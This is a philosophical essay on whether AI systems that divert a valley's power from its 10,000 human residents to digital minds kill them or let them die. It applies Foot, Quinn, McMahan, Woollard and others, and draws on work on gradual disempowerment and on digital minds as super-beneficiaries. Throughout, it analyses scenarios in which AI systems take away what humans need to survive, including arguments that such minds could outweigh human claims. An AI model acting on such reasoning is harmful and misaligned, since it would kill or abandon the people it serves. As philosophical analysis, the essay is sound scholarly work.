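# Whether Diverting Resources from Humans to Digital Minds Is Doing Harm or Withdrawing Aid

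## The question and what depends on the answer

Moral philosophers distinguish doing harm, which is bringing a harm about, from allowing harm, which is failing to prevent one. When the harm is death, this is the distinction between killing and letting die, and on many moral views killing is much harder to justify. The distinction is hard to apply when people die because something they lived on has gone to someone else. An economy run by AI systems might one day stop supplying people with food, power or water and use those resources for machines whose own interests matter morally. It is unclear whether anyone would then have killed the people who died or only let them die.

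Take a valley with a 30 MW power plant run by AI systems. The valley's 10,000 residents need 1 kW each to live, which comes to 10 MW. The other 20 MW runs 200,000 digital minds at 100 W each, a digital mind being a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests matter morally. At that rate the residents' 10 MW could run 100,000 more digital minds, ten for every resident. The residents could lose their share in several ways:

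- The AI systems stop delivering power to the houses and send it to new computers.
- The residents have generators and batteries of their own, and the AI systems take them.
- Nobody switches anything off, but the machines that used to repair the residents' part of the grid now work elsewhere, and the lines decay.
- Power goes to whoever pays most, and the residents cannot match the bids.
- The residents' old supply is failing and they plan to dam a river that nobody owns. The AI systems dam it first.
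- A great many separate agents each draw a little more power, none of them enough for a resident to notice.

All of these cases are "diversions", meaning changes by which resources that supplied humans, or would have, go to digital minds. The term leaves open whether the change is a harm. Each case has the same outcome, with 10,000 people dead and 100,000 more digital minds running. Yet taking the generators looks much like murder, while damming the river looks like claiming the water before anyone else does.

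### Digital minds and their claims on resources

It is disputed whether any digital minds exist today. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), they remain "largely hypothetical", and current AI systems have interests that matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. The valley example assumes that its 200,000 minds do matter morally, and the question is what follows.

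*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) is the main source of the argument that such minds could have stronger claims to resources than people do. Its central term is "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The term replaces the more pejorative "utility monster", which Robert Nozick introduced in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. Nozick argued that if a creature gained more from every sacrifice than the victims lost, utilitarianism would seem to require sacrificing everyone to it.

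Shulman and Bostrom list nine paths by which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Some concern cost and number. Software can be copied quickly and exactly, so digital minds could multiply as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as humans do over centuries. Running a mind on hardware will probably become far cheaper than feeding and housing a body. Faster hardware could let a mind experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Other paths concern the quality of experience. An engineered mind's pleasures need not fade through boredom and tolerance as human pleasures do. Evolution may have made human pains more intense than human pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly so much. A designed mind could have pleasures as strong as the worst pains. The remaining paths involve preferences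 that are unusually strong or very easy to satisfy, goods such as knowledge and friendship, and minds much larger or smaller than ours.

Several of these arguments depend on a contested theory of well-being. The argument that digital minds need fewer resources to live hardly does, and the valley example relies on it. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1 compared with the valley's 10 to 1. They say this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce.

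Experts who have thought about digital minds doubt that super-beneficiaries will matter much soon. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in February and March 2025. They asked what share of all digital welfare would belong to super-beneficiaries ten years after the first digital mind appeared, assuming it was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but the mean of 23.1% suggests that a minority gave much higher estimates. Doubters cited technical barriers and little commercial reason to build such minds. Some suspected that welfare grows more slowly than computing power, and others questioned whether "a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare" means anything.

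Caviola and Saad define a super-beneficiary by individual capacity, with a threshold of more than 1,000 times a typical human's, while Shulman and Bostrom define it by efficiency. A digital mind in the valley that lived exactly as well as a resident, on a tenth of the power, would fall far short of the survey's threshold but still get ten times as much well-being out of each kilowatt. The survey therefore gives little reason to doubt claims that rest on numbers and low running costs. Its respondents expected numbers to grow quickly. By their median estimates, digital minds would collectively match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. These are guesses about a subject with no track record, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are important.

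On a simple utilitarian view, Shulman and Bostrom write, people ought to hand everything to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. This usually doesn't follow on views that recognise rights, where giving away one's own possessions is generous rather than obligatory and redistributing other people's is wrong. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that even on these views, digital minds could weaken human claims to state aid and natural resources without anyone violating a right. If a state pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds that multiply quickly have at least as good a claim to it as people do, equal payments would fall below what a human needs to survive. Payments adjusted to produce equal benefits would go mostly to the minds that live cheaply, since the same money buys a year of life for one of them and a day for a human.

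According to this reply, the danger lies in aid and in the division of common resources, where rights are usually weakest. The reply applies to the valley's residents if their 10 MW is aid that the plant has been giving them, but not if they have a right that nobody take it.

Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise over letting people starve. They illustrate it with a split of 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans, which they think could satisfy both sides almost completely because digital minds would make the world astronomically richer. The growth has to come first, since in the valley, with its fixed 30 MW, 0.01% is 3 kW, enough for three residents. Bostrom and Shulman's later, tentative *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) suggests that existing humanity might keep a significant fraction of all accessible wealth and natural resources, such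 as 10%. It adds that a universal safety net would require limits on how fast AI systems reproduce.

### How people might lose what they live on

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how such losses could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, that need disappears, and people can gradually lose influence without any machine rebelling. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their say in how the economy develops. In the severe version, which they call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

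They describe two physical routes to this. AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as total output grows. Or the economy might become so specialised in serving machines that it no longer maintains the infrastructure and supply chains that humans need to survive. (They add a third mechanism, in which people lose any meaningful part in economic decisions.) These are arguments from incentives and have not yet been tested in a real economy. In the valley, the two physical routes correspond to the residents who cannot match the bids and the lines that nobody repairs. Neither route requires anyone to want the residents dead, or even to make a decision about them.

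Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that they are not arguing about whether present social systems are ethical or just. They describe what people would lose in the severe scenario without sorting the losses into harms and withheld benefits. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, discusses the moral pressure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast. He expects that keeping "legacy" humans alive may come to look irresponsible when the same resources could simulate perhaps millions of more sympathetic and morally superior beings. This is a prediction about attitudes, but calling the humans' upkeep a "use of resources" already treats it as something others spend on them.

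Two other recent papers on AI and moral status come close to the question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which is about how to assess AI consciousness, warns that if people wrongly ascribe consciousness to AI systems, they may divert resources from humans to machines and place a wasteful burden on people and animals. A burden could be either a harm or a lost benefit, and the warning concerns mistaken ascriptions, whereas the valley's digital minds really do have interests. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) deals with the reverse case, in which people would harm an emulated human brain for the sake of others. It argues that we rightly set an extremely high bar for harming some individuals for the sake of a possible benefit to others. The same bar should equally protect the valley's residents against the digital minds, but only if diverting resources harms the residents.

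### The doctrine

Philippa Foot drew the contrast behind that condition in a 1967 paper on abortion. She observed that most of us allow people in poor countries to starve, and that there is surely something wrong with us for doing so. But she thought it nonsense to pretend that only the law distinguishes this from sending them poisoned food. She traced the difference to two things we owe people, aid and non-interference. Rachels (1979) quotes the passage in *Killing and Starving to Death* to attack it, but accepts that it describes what most people believe.

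The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing is the view that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it, other things being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Warren Quinn's 1989 explanation, which is that doing harm and allowing harm conflict with different rights, and the right not to be harmed is much harder to override than the right to be helped.

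Suppose a diversion in the valley counts as killing the residents. The good of running 100,000 more minds then has to override 10,000 people's right not to be killed, and on most views that accept the doctrine, a better total is not enough to do that. Foot held that a judge may not frame and execute one innocent man to stop a riot that would kill five. The ratio in the valley is higher, at ten to one, but the justification is still that the total is better.

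Suppose instead that the diversion only lets the residents die. Then the right against being killed is no obstacle, and the AI systems must choose whom to supply. Shulman and Bostrom's comparison of benefits now has much more force, but it still might not settle the matter. Letting people die can be appalling, as when parents let their children die by not feeding them. Much also depends on whether the 100,000 minds already exist. If they do, and will die without power, lives are at stake on both sides. If they do not exist yet, not creating them lets no one die, and many people think we have no duty to create happy beings.

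The doctrine permits some killings that save a greater number. Many people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, and Derek Parfit used such cases to argue that it should not matter which group a threat is already heading for. Frances Kamm replied with a case in which there are five people on each track. If killing and letting die were morally equivalent, the bystander could choose either track, yet it seems clear that she must not turn the trolley. Applied to the valley, Kamm's reasoning implies that if diverting resources kills the residents, it would be wrong even to trade them for an equal number of digital minds with equally good lives, whereas if diversion only lets them die, it might not matter morally whether the trade is made.

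Rachels denied that the bare difference between killing and letting die ever makes one worse than the other. He argued that killing is wrong mainly because the victim loses his life, and someone we let die loses the same thing. He wanted to raise the duty to feed the starving to the level of the duty not to kill. In the valley, his thesis could work against the residents, whom it might seem to help. If the extra minds exist and will die without power, equivalence means weighing their 100,000 deaths against the residents' 10,000, and the residents lose their best reply, that killing them is worse than letting the minds die. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its outcomes, also deny that the distinction matters in itself.

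Whether an agent kills or lets die does not depend on what the agent intends. A driver who runs someone over by accident has killed her, while a man who watches a child drown so that he can inherit has let the child die. AI systems could therefore kill the residents without bearing them any ill will, or be hostile and only let them die. The distinction also does not depend on how easily the agent could have prevented the death. Throwing a life preserver to a drowning person is easy, but failing to throw it is still letting die. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, not killing is hard work, because the brakes of a light car have failed and its driver must cling to a tree to keep it from rolling into a pedestrian. Even if the AI systems could keep the residents supplied with no effort, that alone would not make a failure to supply them a case of killing.

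The distinction does not determine how much blame someone deserves either. Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with one who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches. Most people think the two are equally bad. Quinn later replied that the doctrine concerns what it takes to justify an act, and that blame for an unjustified act depends much more on motive and expected harm. He pointed out that the police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a house without permission, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than a burglar's.

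Philosophers disagree about whether killing requires an action and letting die is inaction. An actor can spoil a play by not turning up, so inaction can sometimes do harm. A donor who cancels the bank payments that keep a child fed has acted, but many would still say that he lets the child die. An operator who enters a command to end power deliveries to the valley is in much the same position as the donor, at least if the power was the operator's to give.

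## Whether removing a protection is doing harm or allowing it

If someone cuts the power to a house and the people inside die of cold or thirst, he has removed a barrier to those harms without introducing a new one. A barrier here is anything that keeps a harm from reaching a person, such as a safety net, a ventilator or a food supply. Philosophers largely agree that pushing someone off a roof is doing harm and that failing to catch him is allowing it. They disagree about taking away the net below him, and cutting the power looks more like that than like a push.

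### Foot's harmful sequences

Foot (1967) distinguished two kinds of allowing in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In the first, which she called forbearing to prevent, a person could stop a train of events already under way but does not, as when he leaves a tap leaking. In the second, which she called enabling, he removes an obstacle that was holding the events back, as when he pulls out a plug and lets the water flow. On Foot's view, then, a person can allow something by acting.

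Later Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, explained what makes someone the agent of a death. We think of a death as the result of a particular sequence of events, which is what a coroner's verdict describes, and the agent is whoever started that sequence. She afterwards added, in a footnote to another essay, that a person can also keep a sequence going when it would have stopped. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, puts the pieces together as four relations a person can have to a harmful sequence:

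- Initiating it, for example by putting poison in a drink.
- Sustaining it, for example by pouring petrol on a fire that is about to go out.
- Enabling it, by removing a barrier that would have stopped it.
- Forbearing to prevent it.

Initiating and sustaining are ways of doing harm. Enabling and forbearing to prevent are ways of allowing it.

Foot explains why this matters by contrasting our negative rights to non-interference with the positive rights we sometimes have to aid. Interfering typically requires more justification than withholding aid. She compares two rescues. In the first, rescuers are driving to save five people from the tide when they hear of a man who needs saving from something else, and they are allowed to leave him to die. In the second, the man is trapped on the narrow road ahead, in danger only if they drive over him, and they are not allowed to do so even though the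 five will drown. He has no claim to their help that outweighs the claims of the five, but he still has a claim not to be run over.

Foot's example of a scarce drug is closer to the valley case. One patient needs the whole supply to survive, and five others need a fifth of it each. The doctors may treat the five, because they are choosing whom to aid. If the residents' 10 MW is like the drug, and the extra digital minds already exist and will die without power, the same reasoning favours the minds, since one resident's kilowatt would keep ten of them alive.

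The residents are already using their power, though, whereas Foot's doctors have not yet given the drug to anyone. Her remarks about respirators suggest that she would not have put much weight on this difference. She thought that turning off a respirator might be called killing but was morally no different from allowing someone to die, and that a respirator which had to be turned on every morning would raise the same moral problems. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter whether the valley's houses get power by default or only when the plant receives a new command each day.

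Warren Quinn objected that people can allow a harm that was not yet threatening anyone. A man usually lights his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel, but one day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour freezes. The man lets his neighbour die, yet it seems odd to say that the neighbour was in danger beforehand. Woollard replies in her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that the fatal sequence has to be suitably independent of the agent's behaviour, whenever it starts. But she concedes that Foot never explained this independence. It can't mean that the agent makes no difference to the outcome, because someone who allows a harm could usually have prevented it. The line between sustaining a sequence and enabling it is unclear for the same reason.

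In *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, Liu also objects that Foot illustrates the greater strength of negative rights without explaining it. We might think these rights are stronger only because we already believe that killing is worse than letting die. Liu's own explanation is that killing someone involves an extra evil, unjust interference with her authority over her life. This explanation helps the residents only if cutting off their power interferes with something they had authority over.

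### Quinn's test of the most direct contribution

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) proposed asking which of an agent's contributions most directly explains the harm. If it is an action, the agent did the harm, and if it is a failure to act, the agent allowed it. A doctor who treats one patient while another dies is acting, but her action explains the death only by explaining why she didn't treat the patient who died, so her most direct contribution is an inaction. Critics object that Quinn takes the difference between action and inaction for granted. Jonathan Bennett asked, in effect, why pushing a boulder shouldn't count as failing to leave it where it is.

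Quinn made one exception, which matters a good deal for automated systems. In his example, you are on a train heading towards drowning people you want to save, and someone is tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach the drowning people. Quinn held that you kill the person on the track even though you do nothing, because the train is acting for you. If you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and wouldn't have minded if someone else had stopped it, you would only be letting the person die.

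Suppose a scheduling program in the valley starts moving power from the houses to the computers without any new command. If an operator sees this and lets it continue because he wants the power for digital minds, then by Quinn's reasoning he kills the residents. If he fails to intervene because he is dealing with a fire elsewhere, and would be glad to see the program stopped, he lets them die. Intentions don't generally settle whether someone kills or lets die, but when the harm comes from the agent's own machine, Quinn's classification depends partly on why the agent leaves it running.

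Quinn also tried to explain why the constraint on killing exists. If morality made killing no harder to justify than letting die, a man trapped on a road could object to being run over only when he stood to lose more than others stood to gain. The balance of losses and gains would already protect him in those cases, so his own say would add nothing. His body would not really be his, and would seem "to belong to the human community". In the valley, such a morality would let someone kill a resident whenever the kilowatt the resident used could save ten digital minds.

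Frances Howard-Snyder replied that Quinn's argument doesn't pick out anything special about negative rights, since ranking rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half would also give people some say over themselves. The argument is also hard to apply here because it concerns people's bodies, and an operator who cuts the power never touches one. Anyone who uses it to defend the residents has to explain why the residents' say extends to the electricity. Woollard's later work tries to explain this by treating belongings in much the same way as bodies.

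### What would have happened without the agent

Another approach is to check whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. Shelly Kagan, who thinks no such test succeeds, considered this one and imagined two princes. The elder inherits the throne, while the younger wastes the money their father left him and has to ask the king for something to eat. He gets nothing and starves. Had the elder prince never been born, the younger would have worn the crown and eaten well, so by this test the king kills him, although he plainly only lets him die.

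In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett distinguished making something happen from allowing it by considering all the ways the agent could have moved. If someone pushes a parked vehicle and it rolls off a cliff, he made it fall, because nearly every other movement open to him would have spared it. If the vehicle was already rolling and he could have stopped it by putting a rock in its path, he allowed it to fall, because nearly every movement open to him would have had the same result. In the standard objection, a man called Henry is sitting in a room full of metallic dust. If he keeps perfectly still, the dust will settle, close a circuit and set off an explosion that kills someone. Almost any movement would prevent this, so on Bennett's test Henry kills by keeping still, and few people agree. Bennett accepted the result and suggested that we wrongly assume stillness is always a way of allowing.

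These tests assume one person facing one harm, and they give strange results when the agent is a whole economy. Suppose the AI-run plant replaced an older power station, which then closed. Without the AI economy, the old station would still be supplying the houses, so Kagan's test would count the economy as a killer even if it had merely declined to supply them, just as it did the king. But one could as easily imagine a history without the economy in which the valley stayed poor and most of the residents were never born. The test gives no way to choose between these histories.

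Asking what would happen if the agent were suddenly absent errs in the opposite direction, by treating some killings as letting die. If every AI system in the valley stopped tonight, the plant would stop too, and the residents would soon die. By this test, the economy would only be letting them die even if it poisoned their water, at least if the harm in question is simply their death within the week. The more heavily people depended on the economy, the less its actions could count as killing them under this test.

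Economies also contain many agents who can replace one another. Howard-Snyder described an assassin, Sassan, who shoots his victim while a second assassin waits to do it if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could save the victim by shooting the second assassin instead, but most of the other things he could do would still leave the victim dead. So on Bennett's test he only lets the victim die, though he obviously kills him. Similarly, if an AI firm cut off the residents when a competitor would otherwise have done so, by these tests the firm would only be allowing the harm. The same would be true of any competitor in its position. Woollard traces the mistake to the assumption that doing a harm requires making the difference to whether it happens. She thinks we should look at the sequence that actually led to the death.

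Bennett's test is hard to apply to machines because it compares possible movements of a human body by how specific they are in space and time, and software has no obvious equivalent. If power flows to the houses until someone sends a particular command, almost anything else the operator could do would keep the residents alive. If the plant has to send exactly the right instructions every second to keep the grid stable, almost anything else would cut off their power. So the same loss of power could be something the operator does at one plant and allows at another. Foot's remark about the respirator rules out this kind of dependence on engineering.

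### Nets, respirators and trapdoors

Three cases show why removing a barrier is hard to classify as doing or allowing harm. In Jeff McMahan's Burning Building, a person jumps from a burning building. A firefighter puts a self-standing net below him and hurries off to other work, but the jumper's enemy pulls the net away. In Hospital, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it, and she unplugs him to save them. In Gallows, an innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever.

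All three agents actively remove something that was keeping a person alive. Yet the enemy and the person at the gallows seem to kill, while the doctor seems to let her patient die. The problem extends to ordinary killings. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier. If removing a barrier were always a way of allowing harm, many shootings would seem to be cases of letting someone die.

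Quinn and Bennett treat every active removal of a barrier as doing harm. In one version of Bennett's vehicle story, someone kicks away a rock that would have stopped the vehicle, and Bennett says this person obviously makes the vehicle fall. This view easily classes the enemy and the person at the gallows as doing harm, but it also implies that the doctor kills. Quinn suggested that "special amendments" might deal with some withdrawals of help, but he never supplied them.

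Samuel Rickless takes the opposite view, that all such removals allow harm. He argues that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement of Burning Building. If a firefighter moves the net to save five other people, he only lets the first jumper die, and Rickless thinks the same of a passer-by who moves it for that reason. But he says that pulling the lever in Gallows starts a new sequence, because nothing was threatening the man on the trapdoor until then, whereas the jumper was already falling.

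Quinn's furnace case poses a problem for this last step. The elderly neighbour wasn't under threat either until his fuel was about to run out, but the man who leaves him only lets him die. So the absence of an earlier threat isn't enough to show that someone has started a new sequence. Rickless could reply that the person at the gallows acts and the man with the furnace doesn't, but then his view would rely partly on action to draw a distinction it was meant to draw with sequences.

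Another view is that some removals do harm and others allow it. McMahan says this depends on who provided the protection, whether it was already working, and whether it could continue unaided, while Woollard says it depends on who the protection belongs to. Others have concluded that removing a protection is neither doing harm nor allowing it.

### Proposals for a third category

Matthew Hanser calls the third category preventing people from being saved. Conceptually, this is neither doing nor allowing harm, but Hanser thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal. Preventing a rescue is worse when the resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent, which explains why the enemy who takes the firefighter's net acts much worse than a doctor who reassigns a respirator. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the person who pulls the lever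 in Gallows owns the trapdoor, McMahan's view may wrongly imply that the owner merely lets the man die. Hanser seems to face much the same problem, unless he can show that Gallows isn't a case of preventing a rescue.

Timothy Hall prefers the term "denials of resources" and considers them conceptually and morally distinct from both doing and allowing harm. He argues that nobody has shown what denying someone a resource has in common with failing to act. He adds that the morality of such a denial depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which is not true of ordinary killing or failing to rescue. He also argues that the constraint on ordinary harming comes from personal rights that exist before any political order, while the constraints on denying resources do not. If the valley residents' protection comes from political arrangements, it may be only as secure as those arrangements.

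Woollard's work suggests an answer to Hall. Rights to a resource might matter because they determine whether taking it away counts as doing or allowing harm. If so, their importance would not be evidence for a third category.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland developed the most detailed version in a book on global poverty. According to *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard 2019), they look for two features. The first is a relevant action, meaning that the agent was relevant to the harm through something she did, and the second is a complete causal process from that action to the harm. If Sue pushes a cart downhill into Bill, both are present and she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she doesn't block it with a rock, both are absent and she allows harm. If she removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, there is a relevant action but no complete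 process from her to Bill. Barry and Øverland call this enabling harm and, unlike Foot, don't treat it as a kind of allowing.

They think a person should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. This is because people who do harm or enable it impose a burden that would not otherwise have arisen, and people who do harm have more control over whether this happens than people who enable it.

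Woollard's main objection is to Barry and Øverland's account of a complete causal process. They explain it through the transfer or release of energy, but a bank transfer or a new law can also be part of an unbroken sequence. In her counterexample, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, and his car is in its path. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder kills Victor. Bob transfers no energy to Victor, but Woollard thinks he does harm because the car was rightfully Victor's and was protecting him. If she is right, removing a barrier can be doing harm rather than merely enabling it.

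### How people classify these cases

Experiments provide some support for a third category, but also cast doubt on the judgements behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry, Matthew Lindauer and Øverland found in 2014 that people treat removing a barrier as distinct from both doing and allowing. Barry and Øverland also say that judgements about these cases are fragile. People are much more inclined to say that Sue does harm by removing the rock if she knows Bill will be badly hurt and could easily have left it alone. Those facts affect how badly she behaves, but not how the rock, the cart and Bill are causally related.

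Fiery Cushman and co-authors concluded in 2008 that moral appraisals affect whether people classify behaviour as doing or allowing. In 2020 David Rodríguez-Arias and co-authors reported a similar effect in end-of-life scenarios, where the distinction is especially important because treatment may be withdrawn. Cushman's group did not regard their finding as a special threat to the distinction, since moral appraisal also influences what people say about causation and intention.

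Using the classification to decide whether a diversion is justified can be circular. Someone who already thinks the digital minds deserve the power may call the cut-off letting die, while someone who already thinks the cut-off is an outrage may call it killing. Each could then cite the classification to support the view they based it on.

Wording matters as well. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same certain option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the reversal to people minding a loss more than a missed gain. People might therefore judge the same event differently when told "the residents lose their power" than when told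 "the plant no longer provides power to the residents".

Frances Kamm replied that our judgements about doing and allowing don't reduce to a dislike of losses. A driver taking five healthy people to get antivenom before poisonous snakes reach the town is not permitted to run over one person blocking the road, even though the five also stand to lose their lives. She added that the right baseline for distinguishing doing from allowing is usually what would happen if the agent didn't intervene. Camilla Colombo objected that this already assumes a particular account of the distinction. It is also hard to say what not intervening would mean for a system that controls the plant every second. Colombo thinks the distinction is a reliable guide in standard cases but less reliable in unusual or underdescribed ones, and a valley run by AI systems is surely unusual.

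### Switching off the residents' supply

Suppose an AI system at the plant sends a single command that cuts the line to the houses and sends their 10 MW to new computers. It bears the residents no ill will, and they die of cold and thirst. None of these philosophers discusses such a case, but their accounts can be applied to it:

- For Foot, this is enabling and so a way of allowing harm, provided that the cold and thirst count as sequences the AI system did not start.
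- For Quinn, it is doing harm, because the system's most direct contribution is sending the command.
- On the test Kagan considered, the answer depends on what the valley would have been like without the AI system.
- For Bennett, it is doing harm if power would have kept flowing without the command, though he thinks the difference has no moral importance in itself.
- For Rickless, it is allowing harm if the residents were already under threat, and doing harm if they were like the man on the trapdoor.
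- For Hanser, it is preventing people from being saved, which is morally like letting them die unless the power belonged to someone other than the system.
- For Hall, it is a denial of resources, and its justification depends largely on who had a right to the power.
- For Barry and Øverland, it is enabling harm, which is harder to justify than allowing it and easier than doing it.
- For McMahan and Woollard, the description so far doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out who provided the power and whose it was.

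Rickless's condition is hard to apply even when we know all the physical facts. In winter, only the heating protects residents from cold that is already there, so they resemble the jumper above the net. But a person with running water is not already on the way to dying of thirst, just as the man standing on the trapdoor is not already on the way to being hanged. The same command might then count as letting some residents die of cold but killing others by thirst, which is a strange moral distinction.

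Foot's account has a problem when the AI systems take the residents' own generators. Taking them also removes a barrier, so it would seem to be enabling harm and therefore allowing it. But Foot held that taking someone's property violates a right to non-interference, and that violating such a right means starting a new sequence of events. She can't keep this connection between rights and sequences and also classify the seizure as only allowing harm. To distinguish taking the generators from ending the plant's deliveries, her account would have to consider who owned the barrier.

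## McMahan's test for withdrawn aid

Foot's account has trouble with the generators because it ignores where a barrier came from, which is central to Jeff McMahan's account. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, McMahan (1993) argues that someone who removes a barrier lets the victim die only if he provided the barrier himself and it either still requires further contributions from him or is not yet protecting anyone. Otherwise he kills the victim. On this view, a person who stops partway through helping is simply not helping. Once the victim is safe without further help, the helper has no aid left to stop giving, so removing the barrier puts her back in danger.

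### Where the conditions come from

McMahan thinks the enemy who pulls away the net in Burning Building kills the jumper. In a second version, the firefighter moves the net himself because two people at another building need it, and McMahan thinks the firefighter lets the jumper die. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes a similar pair involving a respirator. An enemy who sneaks into the hospital and switches it off kills the patient, while a doctor who switches it off with official approval lets the patient die. If McMahan is right about these pairs, Quinn is wrong that every active removal does harm, and Foot is wrong that every removal allows it.

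McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a woman who finds herself connected to an unconscious violinist with failing kidneys. If she disconnects herself, he dies of his kidney disease. He would die of the same disease if an enemy crept in at night and disconnected him, but McMahan thinks it absurd to say that the enemy merely allows him to die. So removing aid doesn't count as letting someone die just because an existing illness causes the death.

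Using force on the victim also does not by itself turn withdrawing aid into killing. In another of McMahan's cases, a swimmer is hauling a drowning man to shore when the man panics and starts to drag him under. The swimmer shoves him away and swims off. If the swimmer had never tried to help, he would only have let the man die, and McMahan thinks it absurd that a failed rescue could make him a killer.

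A provider doesn't have to intend to help. If the prow of a boat is pushing an unconscious man towards the shore, the person steering is saving him even if she hasn't noticed. If she then notices and drops anchor to fish, she lets him die. So an AI system could be the residents' provider even if it supplied them only as a by-product of something else. Someone who acts on the provider's behalf, such as a doctor who flips the switch because the woman can't reach it, also lets the victim die.

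The requirement that the aid still depend on the provider comes from a case about a leak. An earthquake cracks a pipe at a factory, and a worker seals it before any toxic chemicals reach the water supply. Years later he removes the seal, and the chemicals kill someone. McMahan says the worker kills the victim, even though he provided the seal, because the seal no longer depended on him and the victim would have been safe if he had stayed away. If he had instead been holding the crack shut with his hands and let go, by McMahan's reasoning he would have let the victim die, since he would only have stopped protecting them.

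The Impoverished Village case shows why it matters whether aid has begun to work. A man has given his accountant full power over his finances, and because of a misunderstanding the accountant is about to sign away 10% of the man's income to save people in a remote village. The man phones to stop him. The money might keep the villagers alive with no further help from the man, but it hasn't reached them yet. Cancelling the payment therefore seems no different from declining to give, and McMahan counts it as letting the villagers die.

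The net in Burning Building stays in place by itself, like the seal on the pipe. But the firefighter who removes it can still count as letting the jumper die, because the net hasn't caught the jumper yet.

McMahan's general definition, from the 2002 book, is that an agent lets a victim die, and does not kill him, if:

- There was some chance that the victim would die within a certain period, independently of anything the agent might do.
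- The agent is not responsible for that risk.
- The victim dies.
- The victim could have survived if the agent had provided help or protection, or had gone on providing it.

The responsibility condition covers people who create a danger and then prevent it from causing harm. Someone who poisons a man, keeps him alive with a machine and then switches the machine off has killed him. McMahan says that switching it off is, in itself, letting him die, but that it turns the earlier poisoning into a killing. If the AI systems had wrecked the residents' old power supply before connecting them to the plant, ending the deliveries could likewise turn that earlier act into a killing.

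### Four ways to lose the power

McMahan did not write about AI systems, but his test applies to the valley. In each case below, as before, all the residents die and their power goes to additional digital minds. In the recalled-shipment case, the residents' old power supply is about to fail, and the new panels would have replaced it.

| What happens | Did the remover provide the aid? | Does it still need the provider? | Is it already protecting the residents? | Verdict on McMahan's test |
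|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator stops generating power for the houses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Letting die |
| The operator removes solar panels it gave the residents years ago | Yes | No | Yes | Killing |
| The operator recalls a shipment of solar panels on its way to the houses | Yes | Not once the panels are up | No | Letting die |
| An outside agent cuts the line from the plant | No | Yes | Yes | Killing |

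McMahan says that if he were keeping someone alive with his own life-support machine, he would be letting that person die whether he disconnected the person or just didn't recharge the battery. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter whether the operator stops generating power by opening a switch or by letting the fuel run out. This fits Foot's remark about respirators and avoids the problem with Bennett's test, whose verdict changed with the engineering of the grid.

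Unlike Rickless's view, the test also treats cold and thirst alike. McMahan denies that a threat has to be under way before someone can let a person die of it. He says that parents who go on holiday and leave their baby to starve let it die, although only its own helplessness threatened it. The residents can't supply their own power, so they face a similar threat all the time.

McMahan thinks people call the parents killers because they want to condemn the parents as strongly as possible. He thinks letting the child die is at least as wrong as a typical wrongful killing because of the parents' relationship to the child. Classifying the end of deliveries as letting die therefore doesn't excuse the operator.

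In the solar panel example, whether the operator kills the residents or lets them die depends on the stage the gift has reached. The operator lets them die if it turns the lorries round the day before they arrive, but kills them if it sends a crew to strip the same panels from the roofs a month later. Its reasons and the number of deaths could be the same in both cases. Ordinary gifts work in much the same way, since people can usually change their minds about a present before they hand it over, but taking it back afterwards is closer to theft.

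If this is right, the kind of help the residents accept matters a great deal to them. An operator that might want the power for digital minds has a reason to supply electricity by wire, since it could later stop without killing anyone, whereas if it gave away panels, it could get the power back only by killing. The residents should therefore prefer the panels, even if power from the plant is cheaper.

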